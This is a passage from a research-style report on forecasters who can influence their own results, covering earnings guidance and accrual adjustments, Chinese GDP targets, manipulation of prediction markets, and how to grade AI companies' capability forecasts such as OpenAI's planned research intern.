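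A start-up raising money on the promise of large sales in 2032 has the opposite incentive, because investors are comparing it with other start-ups that have impressive plans and may not fund it if its number is cautious. By the time anyone can check the forecast, the founders will have spent the investment and probably changed the plan several times. AI companies' revenue projections for several years ahead resemble this promise more than they resemble quarterly guidance. In the earlier formula *s* = *W*/(2*K*), where *W* is what a company gains by announcing a higher number and *K* is the value it places on accuracy, *W* is large and positive for the start-up. For the listed company it is often negative, because a higher number is easier to miss.

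One company can face both audiences, and a chief executive could easily be modest about the next quarter and expansive about the next decade in the same presentation. About 30% of the companies with guidance in the survey published forecasts for more than a year ahead. Competitors also listen, and one manager told Call and colleagues that although companies can't legally agree on prices, anyone can publicly announce a planned price rise and see whether the others follow.

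Companies that need money don't always exaggerate their forecasts. Rogers and Stocken left this motive out of their tests because earlier research had found no bias in the earnings forecasts of companies about to raise capital, which face a severe threat of lawsuits. If a listed company sells shares in March and misses its forecast in June, the buyers can sue over a recent statement and a measurable loss, while the start-up's investors have to wait until 2032 to see whether its forecast was right.

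## How results are adjusted to meet a forecast

In December a company can often still change its result for the year, though it is too late to change the forecast it made in February. Suppose it forecast a profit of $100 million and is heading for $97 million. Its sales staff might work weekends and win enough new customers to make up the difference. It might cancel some promising research, or offer discounts so that January's customers buy in December. Or its accountants might lower their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills, which raises profit without any change in sales or spending.

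In the earlier formula *R* = *Y* + *m*, *R* is the graded result, *Y* is what happened, and *m* is the adjustment made in measuring it. All of these actions bring *R* to 100, but only the accountants' change is entirely part of *m*.

| Action | Y | m | R | Likely effect on next year's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning new customers | 100 | 0 | 100 | Higher, if the customers stay |
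| Pulling sales forward with discounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | Lower, by more than $3 million |
| Assuming fewer unpaid bills | 97 | +3 | 100 | Lower by $3 million, if the assumption was wrong |

The December discounts count as part of *Y* because they raised the company's actual sales that year, even though they leave its shareholders worse off. A company can therefore have an *m* of zero and still have met its forecast in a way its shareholders would object to.

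### Moving earnings towards the company's own forecast

Companies record sales and costs when they arise, which is often before or after any money moves. Accruals are the accounting entries that cover this difference in timing. Many rest on judgements, such as how many customers won't pay. Researchers use the term "discretionary accruals" for the part that managers could have decided differently.

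Outsiders have to estimate the discretionary part of a company's accruals. If a company reports a profit of $50 million and its operations brought in $42 million in cash, its accruals were $8 million. A researcher might calculate that a company with the same sales growth and equipment would normally have accruals of $5 million, and count the other $3 million as discretionary.

In 1999 the accounting scholar Ron Kasznik tested whether managers who publish annual forecasts use accounting decisions to move reported earnings towards those forecasts, because they fear lawsuits and want a reputation for accuracy. He expected them to raise earnings that would otherwise fall below the forecast and lower earnings that would otherwise exceed it. He also expected more adjustment where a wrong forecast would do more harm, which probably means after a forecast that was too high. He found upward adjustments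 at companies that would otherwise have fallen short.

Bad luck can produce a similar pattern. If customers stop buying, a company misses its forecast and its warehouse fills with unsold goods. These goods raise accruals because the company has paid to make them but hasn't yet counted them as a cost. Accruals will then look unusually high in the same year that earnings disappoint, even if nobody adjusted anything.

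If companies mainly adjust their results upward, their forecasts will look more cautious than they were. Suppose two companies each forecast 100, and one is heading for 97 and the other for 103, so their forecasts are right on average. If the first company raises its result to 100 and the second leaves its result alone, results will exceed forecasts by an average of 1.5. Some of the apparent caution in companies' guidance may therefore come from *m* rather than shading.

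### What executives would sacrifice

Finance executives say they would rather meet a forecast by changing how they run the business than by adjusting the accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 of them and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Few said they would draw on reserves, postpone a charge or change their pension assumptions.

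One interviewee said auditors can challenge a company's accounting policies but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The survey also took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so executives may have been avoiding accounting changes, or just not admitting to them. Another interviewee described adjusting a company's results as turning the screws "just a little bit so that it fits".

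Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital costs 12%. Taking it would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if earnings would fall from $2.00 to $1.90, but at only 59% if they would fall from $1.90 to $1.80. Companies that gave earnings guidance were among those most likely to refuse a project that would make them miss the analysts' forecast.

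The target explains only part of this reluctance. Even when earnings without the project were going to be $1.40, far below what analysts expected, the chance of taking it was only about 52%. An executive who cared only about meeting the target would have had no reason to refuse in that case. Also, only about 10% of executives replied to the survey, and people don't always do what they say they would.

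Some evidence from companies' accounts fits the executives' answers. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found unusual business activity at companies reporting small profits, and weaker signs of it at companies trying to meet analysts' forecasts. A company can raise its reported profit by making more goods than it can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 and sells 100 units. If it makes 100 units, each carries $1 of those costs, and all $100 counts against this year's profit. If it makes 125 units, each carries 80 cents, so only $80 counts against profit, and the other $20 stays in the accounts as part of the value of unsold stock. Profit is $20 higher on the same sales. The extra units exist, so *Y* has changed, but this helps only the person who made the forecast.

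### Counting narrow hits and narrow misses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for adjustments by counting companies on either side of a threshold. Without adjustment, slightly more companies might make a small profit than a small loss, but the number of companies should change gradually from one level of earnings to the next. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and the same pattern for small falls and rises in earnings.

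Suppose 60 companies fall in the interval just below zero, while the intervals on either side contain 90 and 130. A smooth distribution would put about 110 in the middle interval, 50 more than it contains. Chance would typically move this difference by about 13, so a gap of 50 is unlikely to be luck. The same test works with any threshold, and other researchers have found a similar break around companies' own forecasts.

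Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers can create the break themselves. To compare large and small companies, researchers often divide earnings by the share price or the company's market value. Suppose one company earns a cent a share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent a share and its shares cost $1. The profit is 0.1% of the share price, but the loss is 1%. If researchers count companies in intervals half a percent wide, the profit falls in the interval just above zero, but the equally small loss falls outside the interval just below it. Small losses will then look rare if investors value loss-making companies less. A database can have the same effect if it leaves out more companies with small losses than with small profits.

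In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that making the break disappear, as Durtschi and Easton had done, doesn't show that scaling or selection caused it. Durtschi and Easton had used intervals of the same width for companies of every size. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and almost $2 billion in the largest, so an interval that suits one group will be far too wide or too narrow for the other. When they made the intervals proportional to company size, without dividing the earnings by anything, they found a clear break in the three larger groups, but the evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

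Burgstahler and Chuk also cite Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the break at zero disappeared after a 2002 law tightened the rules on company accounts. Scaling and selection hadn't changed, so they can't easily explain this. The finding also suggests that much of the break had come from accounting, because small losses should have stayed rare if companies had switched from adjusting their accounts to cutting research spending.

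Other researchers have tried to remove *m* from the figures. Degiannakis and colleagues found no break at zero in earnings after subtracting the estimated discretionary part. Donelson and colleagues studied companies that later corrected their accounts, and found a break in the original figures but not in the corrected ones. We would expect both results if accounting adjustments caused the break. However, subtracting a different amount from each company's earnings would blur a break whatever its cause.

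The test also depends on honestly reported earnings being spread smoothly, which isn't certain. *Management by the Numbers* (Hemmer and Labro, 2019) models what earnings would look like if managers reported truthfully and used the accounts to make business decisions. A manager who closes a shop as soon as it starts losing money, for example, could make small losses rarer without misreporting anything.

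### What an independent measure would show

If somebody else measures the same quantity, their figure will be *X* = *Y* + *e*, where *e* is their own error. The difference between the two figures is then

*R* − *X* = *m* − *e*

Nobody can tell *m* from the error *e* in a single case. Over many cases, the errors should roughly cancel out if they are unrelated to how close each result was to its target, so the average difference between the two measures will be close to the average *m*. If people met their targets through real work, the two measures should agree as well just above the target as anywhere else, but if they changed only the measurement, *R* should be too high in cases that narrowly succeeded.

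Wasteful action passes this check because discounts in December produce real sales in December. Detecting it requires looking at what happens later, such as the next quarter's sales, or at what the activity was supposed to achieve, such as the results of the research the company didn't cut. The measure must also be outside the forecaster's control, so an AI company's own usage metrics, for example, can't be used to check its milestones.

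Changes to how results are measured tend to get harder to maintain over time. A company that underestimates how many of this year's bills will go unpaid must record the losses when customers don't pay, and it then needs another adjustment to hide them. False growth figures also accumulate. If an economy grows by 6% a year for ten years and its government reports 7%, the reported economy ends up about 10% larger than the real one.

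### Growth targets in China

Chinese local governments set a target for economic growth at the start of each year, and the officials who have to meet it can also influence the growth figures. Their careers can depend on the result. Provinces usually set higher targets than the national government, and cities set higher targets than their provinces, so the pressure increases at lower levels of government.

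Reported growth meets these targets suspiciously often. In *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that prefectures, the level of government below provinces, just met their targets about five times as often as they just missed them. For provinces the ratio was about four to one. The size of the effect depends on the details of the study. In a preliminary version with the same title (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014), the researchers counted 118 narrow successes and 12 narrow misses among prefectures, almost ten to one.

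Some of this was certainly false reporting. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials had inflated the province's fiscal revenue and economic output by more than 20% between 2011 and 2014. Adding up the output reported by each province also gives a rough independent check. In the first half of 2014 the sum exceeded the national total by 12.6%, although part of the excess came from provinces counting the same activity twice.

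Lv and colleagues tried to separate real growth from growth that existed only in the statistics. They used the "Keqiang" indicators, which are named after the former premier Li Keqiang and include electricity use and rail freight. They concluded that the break at the target came mainly from growth that these indicators couldn't explain, which they called paper management. But electricity use and freight don't track output to within a tenth of a percentage point, so growth estimated from them would probably look smooth around the target even if local governments had met it entirely by building roads. Lv and colleagues also found signs of real effort, since the break tended to be clear in places where public spending or bank lending had risen sharply.

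Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, found more real activity. In data on more than 300 cities, growth was at or just above the target 1.5 to 2 times as often as it would have been without the incentive to meet it. Manufacturers in cities that just met their targets reported a jump in sales and in stocks of unsold goods. Chinese statisticians count unsold goods as output, so a factory can raise its city's growth by making more than it sells, much as overproduction raises a company's profit.

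The factories' energy use and pollution jumped too. Companies have less reason to falsify these figures, and a different agency collects them. From the usual relationship between energy, pollution and output, Chen estimated that 85% to 90% of the jump in factories' reported output was real. The estimates for individual industries are much less consistent. In metal products, the estimate is 34% based on energy use and 89% based on pollution.

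Both studies can be right, because Chen's percentage covers only what factories reported, not a city's whole economy. If officials collected honest reports from every factory and then added to the total, Chen's method wouldn't detect it. Cities that just met their targets may also have had real growth for reasons unrelated to the targets, and Chen doesn't claim to have proved that the targets caused the growth.

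Local governments' borrowing is further evidence that they did more than edit statistics, which wouldn't require debt. In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that when a province's growth was one percentage point below its target, its infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4% of its GDP. After 2010, a one-point shortfall in a city was associated with extra local government debt of about 0.76% of GDP. They estimate that overambitious targets added 14% of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019.

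Much of this activity seems to have done little for companies or households. From 2002 to 2008, an extra percentage point of growth in a province was associated with about 1.8 points more revenue growth at listed companies based there and about 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019, Chang and colleagues found almost no relationship between provincial growth and either measure. Wasteful building would explain this, because a road that nobody needs adds to GDP while it is under construction but doesn't help shops sell more afterwards. But false statistics would also weaken these relationships, so the figures can't show how much of the growth was waste and how much was false reporting.

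China Briefing's *China's 2025 Local GDP Results and 2026 Targets* reports that more than half of China's regions missed their growth targets in 2025, including Guangdong, the largest regional economy, which grew by 3.9% against a target of about 5%. Zhou and Ouyang (2026) reported in *Provinces focus on growth quality* that two thirds of provincial governments then lowered their targets for 2026. Missing a target may have become less damaging to officials, or closing the gap may have become too expensive.

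### What a run of narrow successes can prove

If a company's close results are equally likely to land just above or just below its forecast, the chance of 12 in a row landing just above is 1 in 4,096. If the company forecasts cautiously enough to land just above 75% of the time, the chance is about 3%, and about 127 of 4,000 such companies would do it. A long run is therefore good evidence that a company either forecasts below its best guess or acts to meet its forecast. It doesn't show that anyone changed the accounts, because a company can also improve its actual performance, as marathon runners do when they push to finish just under four hours.

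Combining results from many forecasters gives stronger evidence that some of them adjusted their results, but it doesn't identify which ones. Suppose 50 prefectures just meet their targets and 10 just miss, the five-to-one ratio that Lyu and colleagues found. If there would otherwise have been 30 on each side, about 20 of the 50 narrow successes, or 40%, came from adjustment, including real work. The share would be higher if some of the 50 had started further below the target. But on these numbers, accusing a prefecture of adjusting its growth only because it narrowly met its target would be wrong more often than right.

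## Prediction markets resolved or influenced by their participants

In a prediction market, a ticket might pay $1 if a company launches a product by June and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 70 cents, someone who thinks the launch has an 80% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying a ticket, and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance expects to gain 10 cents by selling one. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. That reading is approximate, because traders who have more money or are more willing to take risks move the price further.

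After the deadline, an adjudicator resolves the market by deciding which tickets pay. The price therefore estimates the graded result *R*, which may differ from the actual outcome *Y*. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of happening by the deadline, and traders expect the adjudicator to count one failure in ten as a launch. A ticket worth $1 if the market resolves to "launch" then pays with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the right price is 64 cents.

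### Creators who resolve their own questions

Manifold is a website where people trade on questions with a play currency called mana. Anyone can create a question, and the creator normally resolves it. She can choose yes, no or a percentage, or cancel the market and return everyone's stake. Moderators can overrule a resolution that plainly contradicts the question, but a vague question leaves the creator a lot of discretion. Creators may also trade in their own markets, though some promise not to when the answer depends on their judgement.

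Someone who creates the market "Will I finish my thesis by June?" knows more than the other traders, does the work, and decides whether it counts as finished. Suppose she buys 500 Yes shares at 0.6 mana each. She will receive 500 mana if she finishes, which gives her a reason to work harder. But she will receive the same amount if she declares the thesis finished when she has only a complete draft. If she had bought No shares instead, she would gain mana by not finishing.

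When someone resolves a market about her own thesis, traders who know this will adjust their bets. If they think she will judge herself generously, they will pay more for Yes, and the price can then accurately predict how she resolves the market but not what happens with the thesis. Her reputation limits how generous she can be, since traders can look up how she resolved earlier questions. Reputation helps less when only she can check the answer, such as whether she went running three times a week.

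People can dispute a market's resolution without anyone lying. If a student bets on when she will finish her thesis, submits it in May, and is asked for corrections in July, traders can reasonably disagree about whether she finished in May. She may sincerely prefer the reading under which her own tickets pay.

Manifold publishes a chart that compares prices with resolutions across its markets, but pooled figures can't show whether markets about creators' own goals differ from the rest. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because calibration compares prices with recorded resolutions, which may not match what happened. Suppose 100 personal-goal markets trade at 70%. Sixty creators meet their goals, and ten more count a near miss as a success. The markets look perfectly calibrated, although traders overestimated the creators' success rate by ten percentage points. To detect this,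 someone without a stake would have to regrade a sample of the questions.

### Company markets

Companies run internal prediction markets because employees often know that a project is in trouble before senior managers do. The same employees can also make the project succeed or fail. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models what happens when they bet on it. In the model, optimists bet on success and then have a reason to help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and have a reason to hinder it. Some of the work on both sides is wasted because their efforts cancel out.

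The remaining effort usually doesn't cancel out. In a version of the model with two equally cautious traders, each adds effort until the cost of a little more is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price. Suppose that, after allowing for each other's efforts, the optimist gives the project a 40% chance of success and the pessimist gives it 10%. In the model, the price is then about 21%. The optimist is about 19 points above the price and the pessimist about 11 points below it, so if the cost of effort rises with its square, the optimist works about 1.6 times as hard. The market therefore makes an unlikely project somewhat more likely to succeed. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist works harder, and the market makes a likely project less likely to succeed.

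The model contains no data, and it assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. The size of the effect in a real company depends on the stakes, which have usually been small. Google gave out prizes worth $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 for each active trader.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied the markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Market prices were generally more accurate than the expert forecasts available for comparison. At Ford, the market's average squared error in forecasting weekly car sales was 25% lower than the official forecaster's, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

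The excess optimism among Google's traders came from markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, which employees could influence more than almost anything else they bet on. Markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no statistically significant optimism, and markets on outside news leaned toward pessimism. At Koch, where all the markets were about outside events such as commodity prices, there was hardly any bias. These differences suggest that traders were too optimistic about outcomes because they could influence them. The thesis students were also too optimistic about work they controlled.

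But control can't be the whole explanation. Ford employees who bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features could not influence the result, yet they substantially overestimated the appeal of features that they themselves were divided on. Mood also seems to matter. A 2% rise in Google's share price was associated with prediction market prices 3 to 4 percentage points higher for outcomes that were good for the company, an effect that disappeared within two days. In the version of the paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) describe Google's optimism as the most notable inefficiency in the three companies' markets.

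People working on a project, together with their friends, made about 10% of the trades in Google's prediction markets. They tended to bet on success, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no systematic profits. Employees should have made money if they had been betting on their own projects and then making the bets come true. Some may have bet on success to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page, and others may have believed in their projects. More experienced traders bet against this optimism, which had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied.

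Many of the questions in Google's markets were about quarterly objectives, and the company advised teams to set objectives that they would meet about 65% of the time. Recently hired employees traded more optimistically than others, especially on deadlines and demand. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these employees may not yet have learned that the announced numbers were goals rather than forecasts.

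A low price can also help prevent the failure it predicts. For six quarters, Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave the hire very poor odds. One of the company's leaders told staff that management had noticed the prices, looked into the problem and changed its plans for the team. Google made the hire that quarter. The market may have helped, but management might have changed its plans anyway after six failures.

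### Insiders on public markets

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by saying that he had been following a prediction market about what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, people had bet about $84,000 on which words would come up. Armstrong later said he did it spontaneously after a colleague shared a link. His joke decided the bets of people who had tried to predict what the call would cover.

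Other insiders have traded for profit. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting that the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to place the bets. In February, Kalshi penalised a video editor who had traded on markets about MrBeast, the YouTube star he worked for. It also gave a five-year ban to a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on his own candidacy.

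People use prediction markets to bet on when new AI models will come out and which company will have the best one. An engineer working on a new model may know its release date and may also be able to delay the release. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets.

American law on prediction market contracts differs from the law on shares. It comes from the commodity markets, where a farmer may sell wheat futures because he knows his own harvest will be poor. Traders may generally use their own private information, but not information they obtained by deception or by breaking a duty to keep it secret. The law also forbids manipulation. An employee who trades on her employer's secrets probably breaks these rules, but a person betting on her own plans might not be using anyone else's secret. In March 2026 Polymarket addressed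 this gap with a rule that bars people from trading on outcomes they can influence.

### Votes on disputed outcomes

Polymarket resolves questions through proposals and challenges rather than leaving the decision to the person who asked. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, which they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong. Other people can challenge the answer with their own deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, with more votes for those who hold more of it. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and the others pay a small penalty.

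In March 2025, Polymarket had a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No deal had been reached by then, but token holders voted to resolve the market as Yes. One holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket accepted that the result was not what its users had expected but refused to refund them. A few months later, in a market with more than $200 million of trading, traders argued over whether the jacket and trousers Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit were a suit. Many news outlets had called them one, but token holders voted No.

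The suit raised a genuine question of definition that any adjudicator would have had to settle. The voting system adds other problems. Voters may hold tickets in the market they are judging, and those tickets can be worth much more than the penalty for voting with the minority. The reward for agreeing with the majority also gives each voter a reason to predict the other votes rather than look at the evidence. If everyone expects a large holder to vote Yes, voting Yes pays regardless of what actually happened.

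### Moving the price that settles a bet

A market that resolves automatically can still be manipulated. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single closing price, which a data service calculated from prices on many exchanges. Someone who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push that price to or above the starting price.

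In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, first released in June 2026, Dai, Jia and Yu looked for signs of such manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds of each window jumped by about 50%. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the two outcomes were still almost equally likely, when moving the price is most likely to change the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

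To estimate the money involved, Dai and colleagues classified the 1,613 windows with the largest final bursts, about a tenth of all windows over eight weeks, as manipulated. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of those windows and made at least $2,000 in them.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in other windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
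| Labelled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The labelled manipulators made about $10,000 each in those windows, and the ordinary traders lost about $31 each on average. But the researchers chose the 821 wallets because of their profits, so some may belong to people who were lucky or quick. The Binance records don't identify traders, so the study can't show that the owners of these wallets were the people buying and selling Bitcoin.

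When a side had at least a 90% chance of winning ten seconds before the close, it lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a large burst of trading went against it. A large enough order will move the price regardless of who places it or why, so the comparison shows that late bursts can decide bets but provides little evidence about why people placed the orders.

A change in Polymarket's rules gives better evidence of the motive. From 14 August 2026 the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The extra imbalance at the close, compared with the period before Polymarket had such contracts, fell from 30% to 13% and was no longer larger in the undecided windows. The wallets that met the researchers' definition in the 79 days before the change made $7.4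 million in manipulated windows during those days and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people who win by luck rarely repeat it, but luck doesn't explain why the bursts became smaller.

In the report's earlier terms, a push changes *Y* and leaves *m* at zero, since Bitcoin did trade at the higher price for a few seconds. This is like the company offering discounts in December to meet its annual forecast. A longer contract is harder to push, because by the close the price has usually moved too far for a small trade to matter. For the fifteen-minute version, Dai and colleagues found that final trading rose by only about 7%, with no reversal.

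### Markets that never learn the answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses "self-resolving" in a different sense. Its market has no adjudicator, because the answer is impossible to observe or too expensive to find out, such as whether a policy caused a fall in unemployment. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

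Forecasters earn money by moving the forecast closer to the final one. If the last forecaster says *r*, and you changed the forecast from *a* to *b*, your payment is

*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)]

A participant who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 units if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.09 units if it is 50%.

If the last forecaster came immediately after you, she would rely heavily on your forecast, and you could gain by exaggerating it to push her towards certainty. Honesty pays best only when the last forecaster has seen enough further independent information, unavailable to you, to outweigh your influence. The last few forecasters therefore receive a flat fee, and the payment formula applies only to those far enough from the end.

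Many later forecasters can be needed. Suppose each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove a general bound which implies that, with 45 further clues, the final forecast you should expect is within one percentage point of your honest belief, whatever you report. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice.

The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the question, reasons perfectly and has clues that are independent once the true answer is fixed. Brown and McCormick conclude that the shared starting beliefs are necessary for honesty. Even when all the conditions hold, honesty isn't the only equilibrium, because everyone could repeat the same number. They would then earn nothing, so this is less attractive than considering the evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments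 to test how well the method works.

This kind of market removes one reason to interfere with an event, because a forecaster's payment depends on what later participants say about it. She could still gain by planting evidence that changes their minds. The method would also work poorly for a company's forecasts of its own research, since 45 employees who have read the same internal memo don't each have independent evidence.

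### Do insiders make prices better?

Some economists defend insider trading on prediction markets because the purpose of these markets is to produce accurate prices. If the market price implies a 70% chance that a project will finish on time and an engineer knows it will be late, her trades lower the price and give everyone a more accurate forecast. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that even traders who want to mislead can help, because the money they are willing to lose attracts better-informed traders.

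Traders who know better can profit by correcting a mistaken price, but this works best when nobody can change the event. In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump to win the American presidential election, which temporarily raised the price of that bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market and found that a large trader with mistaken beliefs could move the price, but usually not for long. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders copied the market price and were slow to learn. Other traders can't profit by correcting the price when someone bets on an unlikely event and then makes it happen, because that bet turns out to be right.

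A trader who can cause an event earns most when the market thinks it is least likely. If she buys contracts that pay $1 at 5 cents each and then causes the event, she makes 95 cents on each. At a price of 90 cents, she would make only 10. She therefore has a reason to choose outcomes that other people think unlikely, and to hide her plans until she has finished buying. As a result, the price may be misleading for months before becoming very accurate in the last hour.

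Other traders pay for the insider's profit. They can protect themselves by trading less or demanding better prices, but market prices then reflect less of what they know. People who use the prices may also stop trusting them. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports an experiment in which managers relied too little on market prices when some traders were manipulators. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

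An accurate price can do harm by revealing secrets. If traders with inside information push up the odds of a military raid, the targets can see the price too. A company may not want its rivals to learn its release date from a betting site.

The case for letting insiders trade is therefore strongest in markets like Google's, where the company wants to hear bad news from its staff and the prizes are too small to make sabotage worthwhile. It is weakest for public bets on what one person will say or do, because an insider's trade mostly reveals a decision that the person could simply have announced, and the chance to profit may have changed that decision.

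## AI companies' forecasts of their own capabilities

Anyone grading a company's forecast of its own AI needs the original wording, the date of the forecast, its deadline, any definition that was public at the time, and the name of the adjudicator. The grader can then give both a strict and a lenient verdict. If the original wording was too vague to be proved wrong, the strict verdict should be "undetermined", because counting the forecast as correct would reward the company for being vague.

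### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the company's goal of having "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 (*Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025). These systems would use a lot of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". He added that OpenAI might be quite wrong about its dates. Sam Altman said the company had missed goals "miserably" before, but thought it "plausible" that it would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by then.

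"Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. If OpenAI succeeded, a forecaster who had said 30% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.49, and one who had said 80% would receive 0.04. If OpenAI failed, nobody could have shown that "plausible" was wrong. The next day, The Information dropped the hedge, reporting that OpenAI "expects" to have such systems and calling this a very specific prediction.

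Neither man's presentation included a test for whether a system counted as an intern, though Altman saw the need for one. He said that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had become an overloaded term, and that it was more useful to set a dated goal for an automated researcher and define what that meant.

Descriptions of the intern varied over the following months. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the intern would have to handle "end-to-end work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments. That is a demanding standard, although larger autonomous projects had been reserved in the livestream for the system due in 2028. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the intern would do tasks that would take a person a few days.

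In April an interviewer asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know when it had succeeded. He answered, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly on its own and how specific its instructions must be. He gave no number for either. In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern.

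On 6 September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks had been public since March, so the company didn't choose it after seeing its results. But the previous October, Pachocki had said the intern would speed up research, while the September definition covers which tasks it can do. A system could meet the definition without speeding up research if, for example, checking its work took as long as doing it.

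### What OpenAI's figures measure

Most of the figures OpenAI published with its announcement show how much its researchers use AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) rather than what the agents can do.

| Figure | What it measures | Does it bear on the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rates on researchers' tasks rose from January to July | How often agents finish work of a given length | Yes |
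| People intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | How much help agents need | Yes |
| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | How long agents run | No |
| The median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day | Spending, at the prices customers pay | No |
| Experiments per researcher reached a record in August | Research activity | Only indirectly; computing power also grew |
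| Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help | Which questions agents can answer | Only indirectly |

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work, added up over agents that often run at the same time. An agent that takes twice as long over the same job adds twice as much to the total, so the figure does not measure productivity.

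The success rates are better evidence, but an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents do worse on work that is hard to check, the published rates overstate how often they succeed across research as a whole.

The frequent interventions don't disqualify the system, since the definition allows human direction. But a task that takes a skilled researcher three days is about 24 hours of work, while OpenAI's intervention figure covers only tasks of up to one working day. The company also said agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

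In November, OpenAI published new measurements in which its agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

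The definition doesn't set a success rate the intern has to reach, though 46% on half a day's work seems low for a system that can do several days' work. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers assign, so if they assign harder ones as the agents improve, the agents can get much better without the rate rising.

### What outsiders found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days, which fits OpenAI's definition well.

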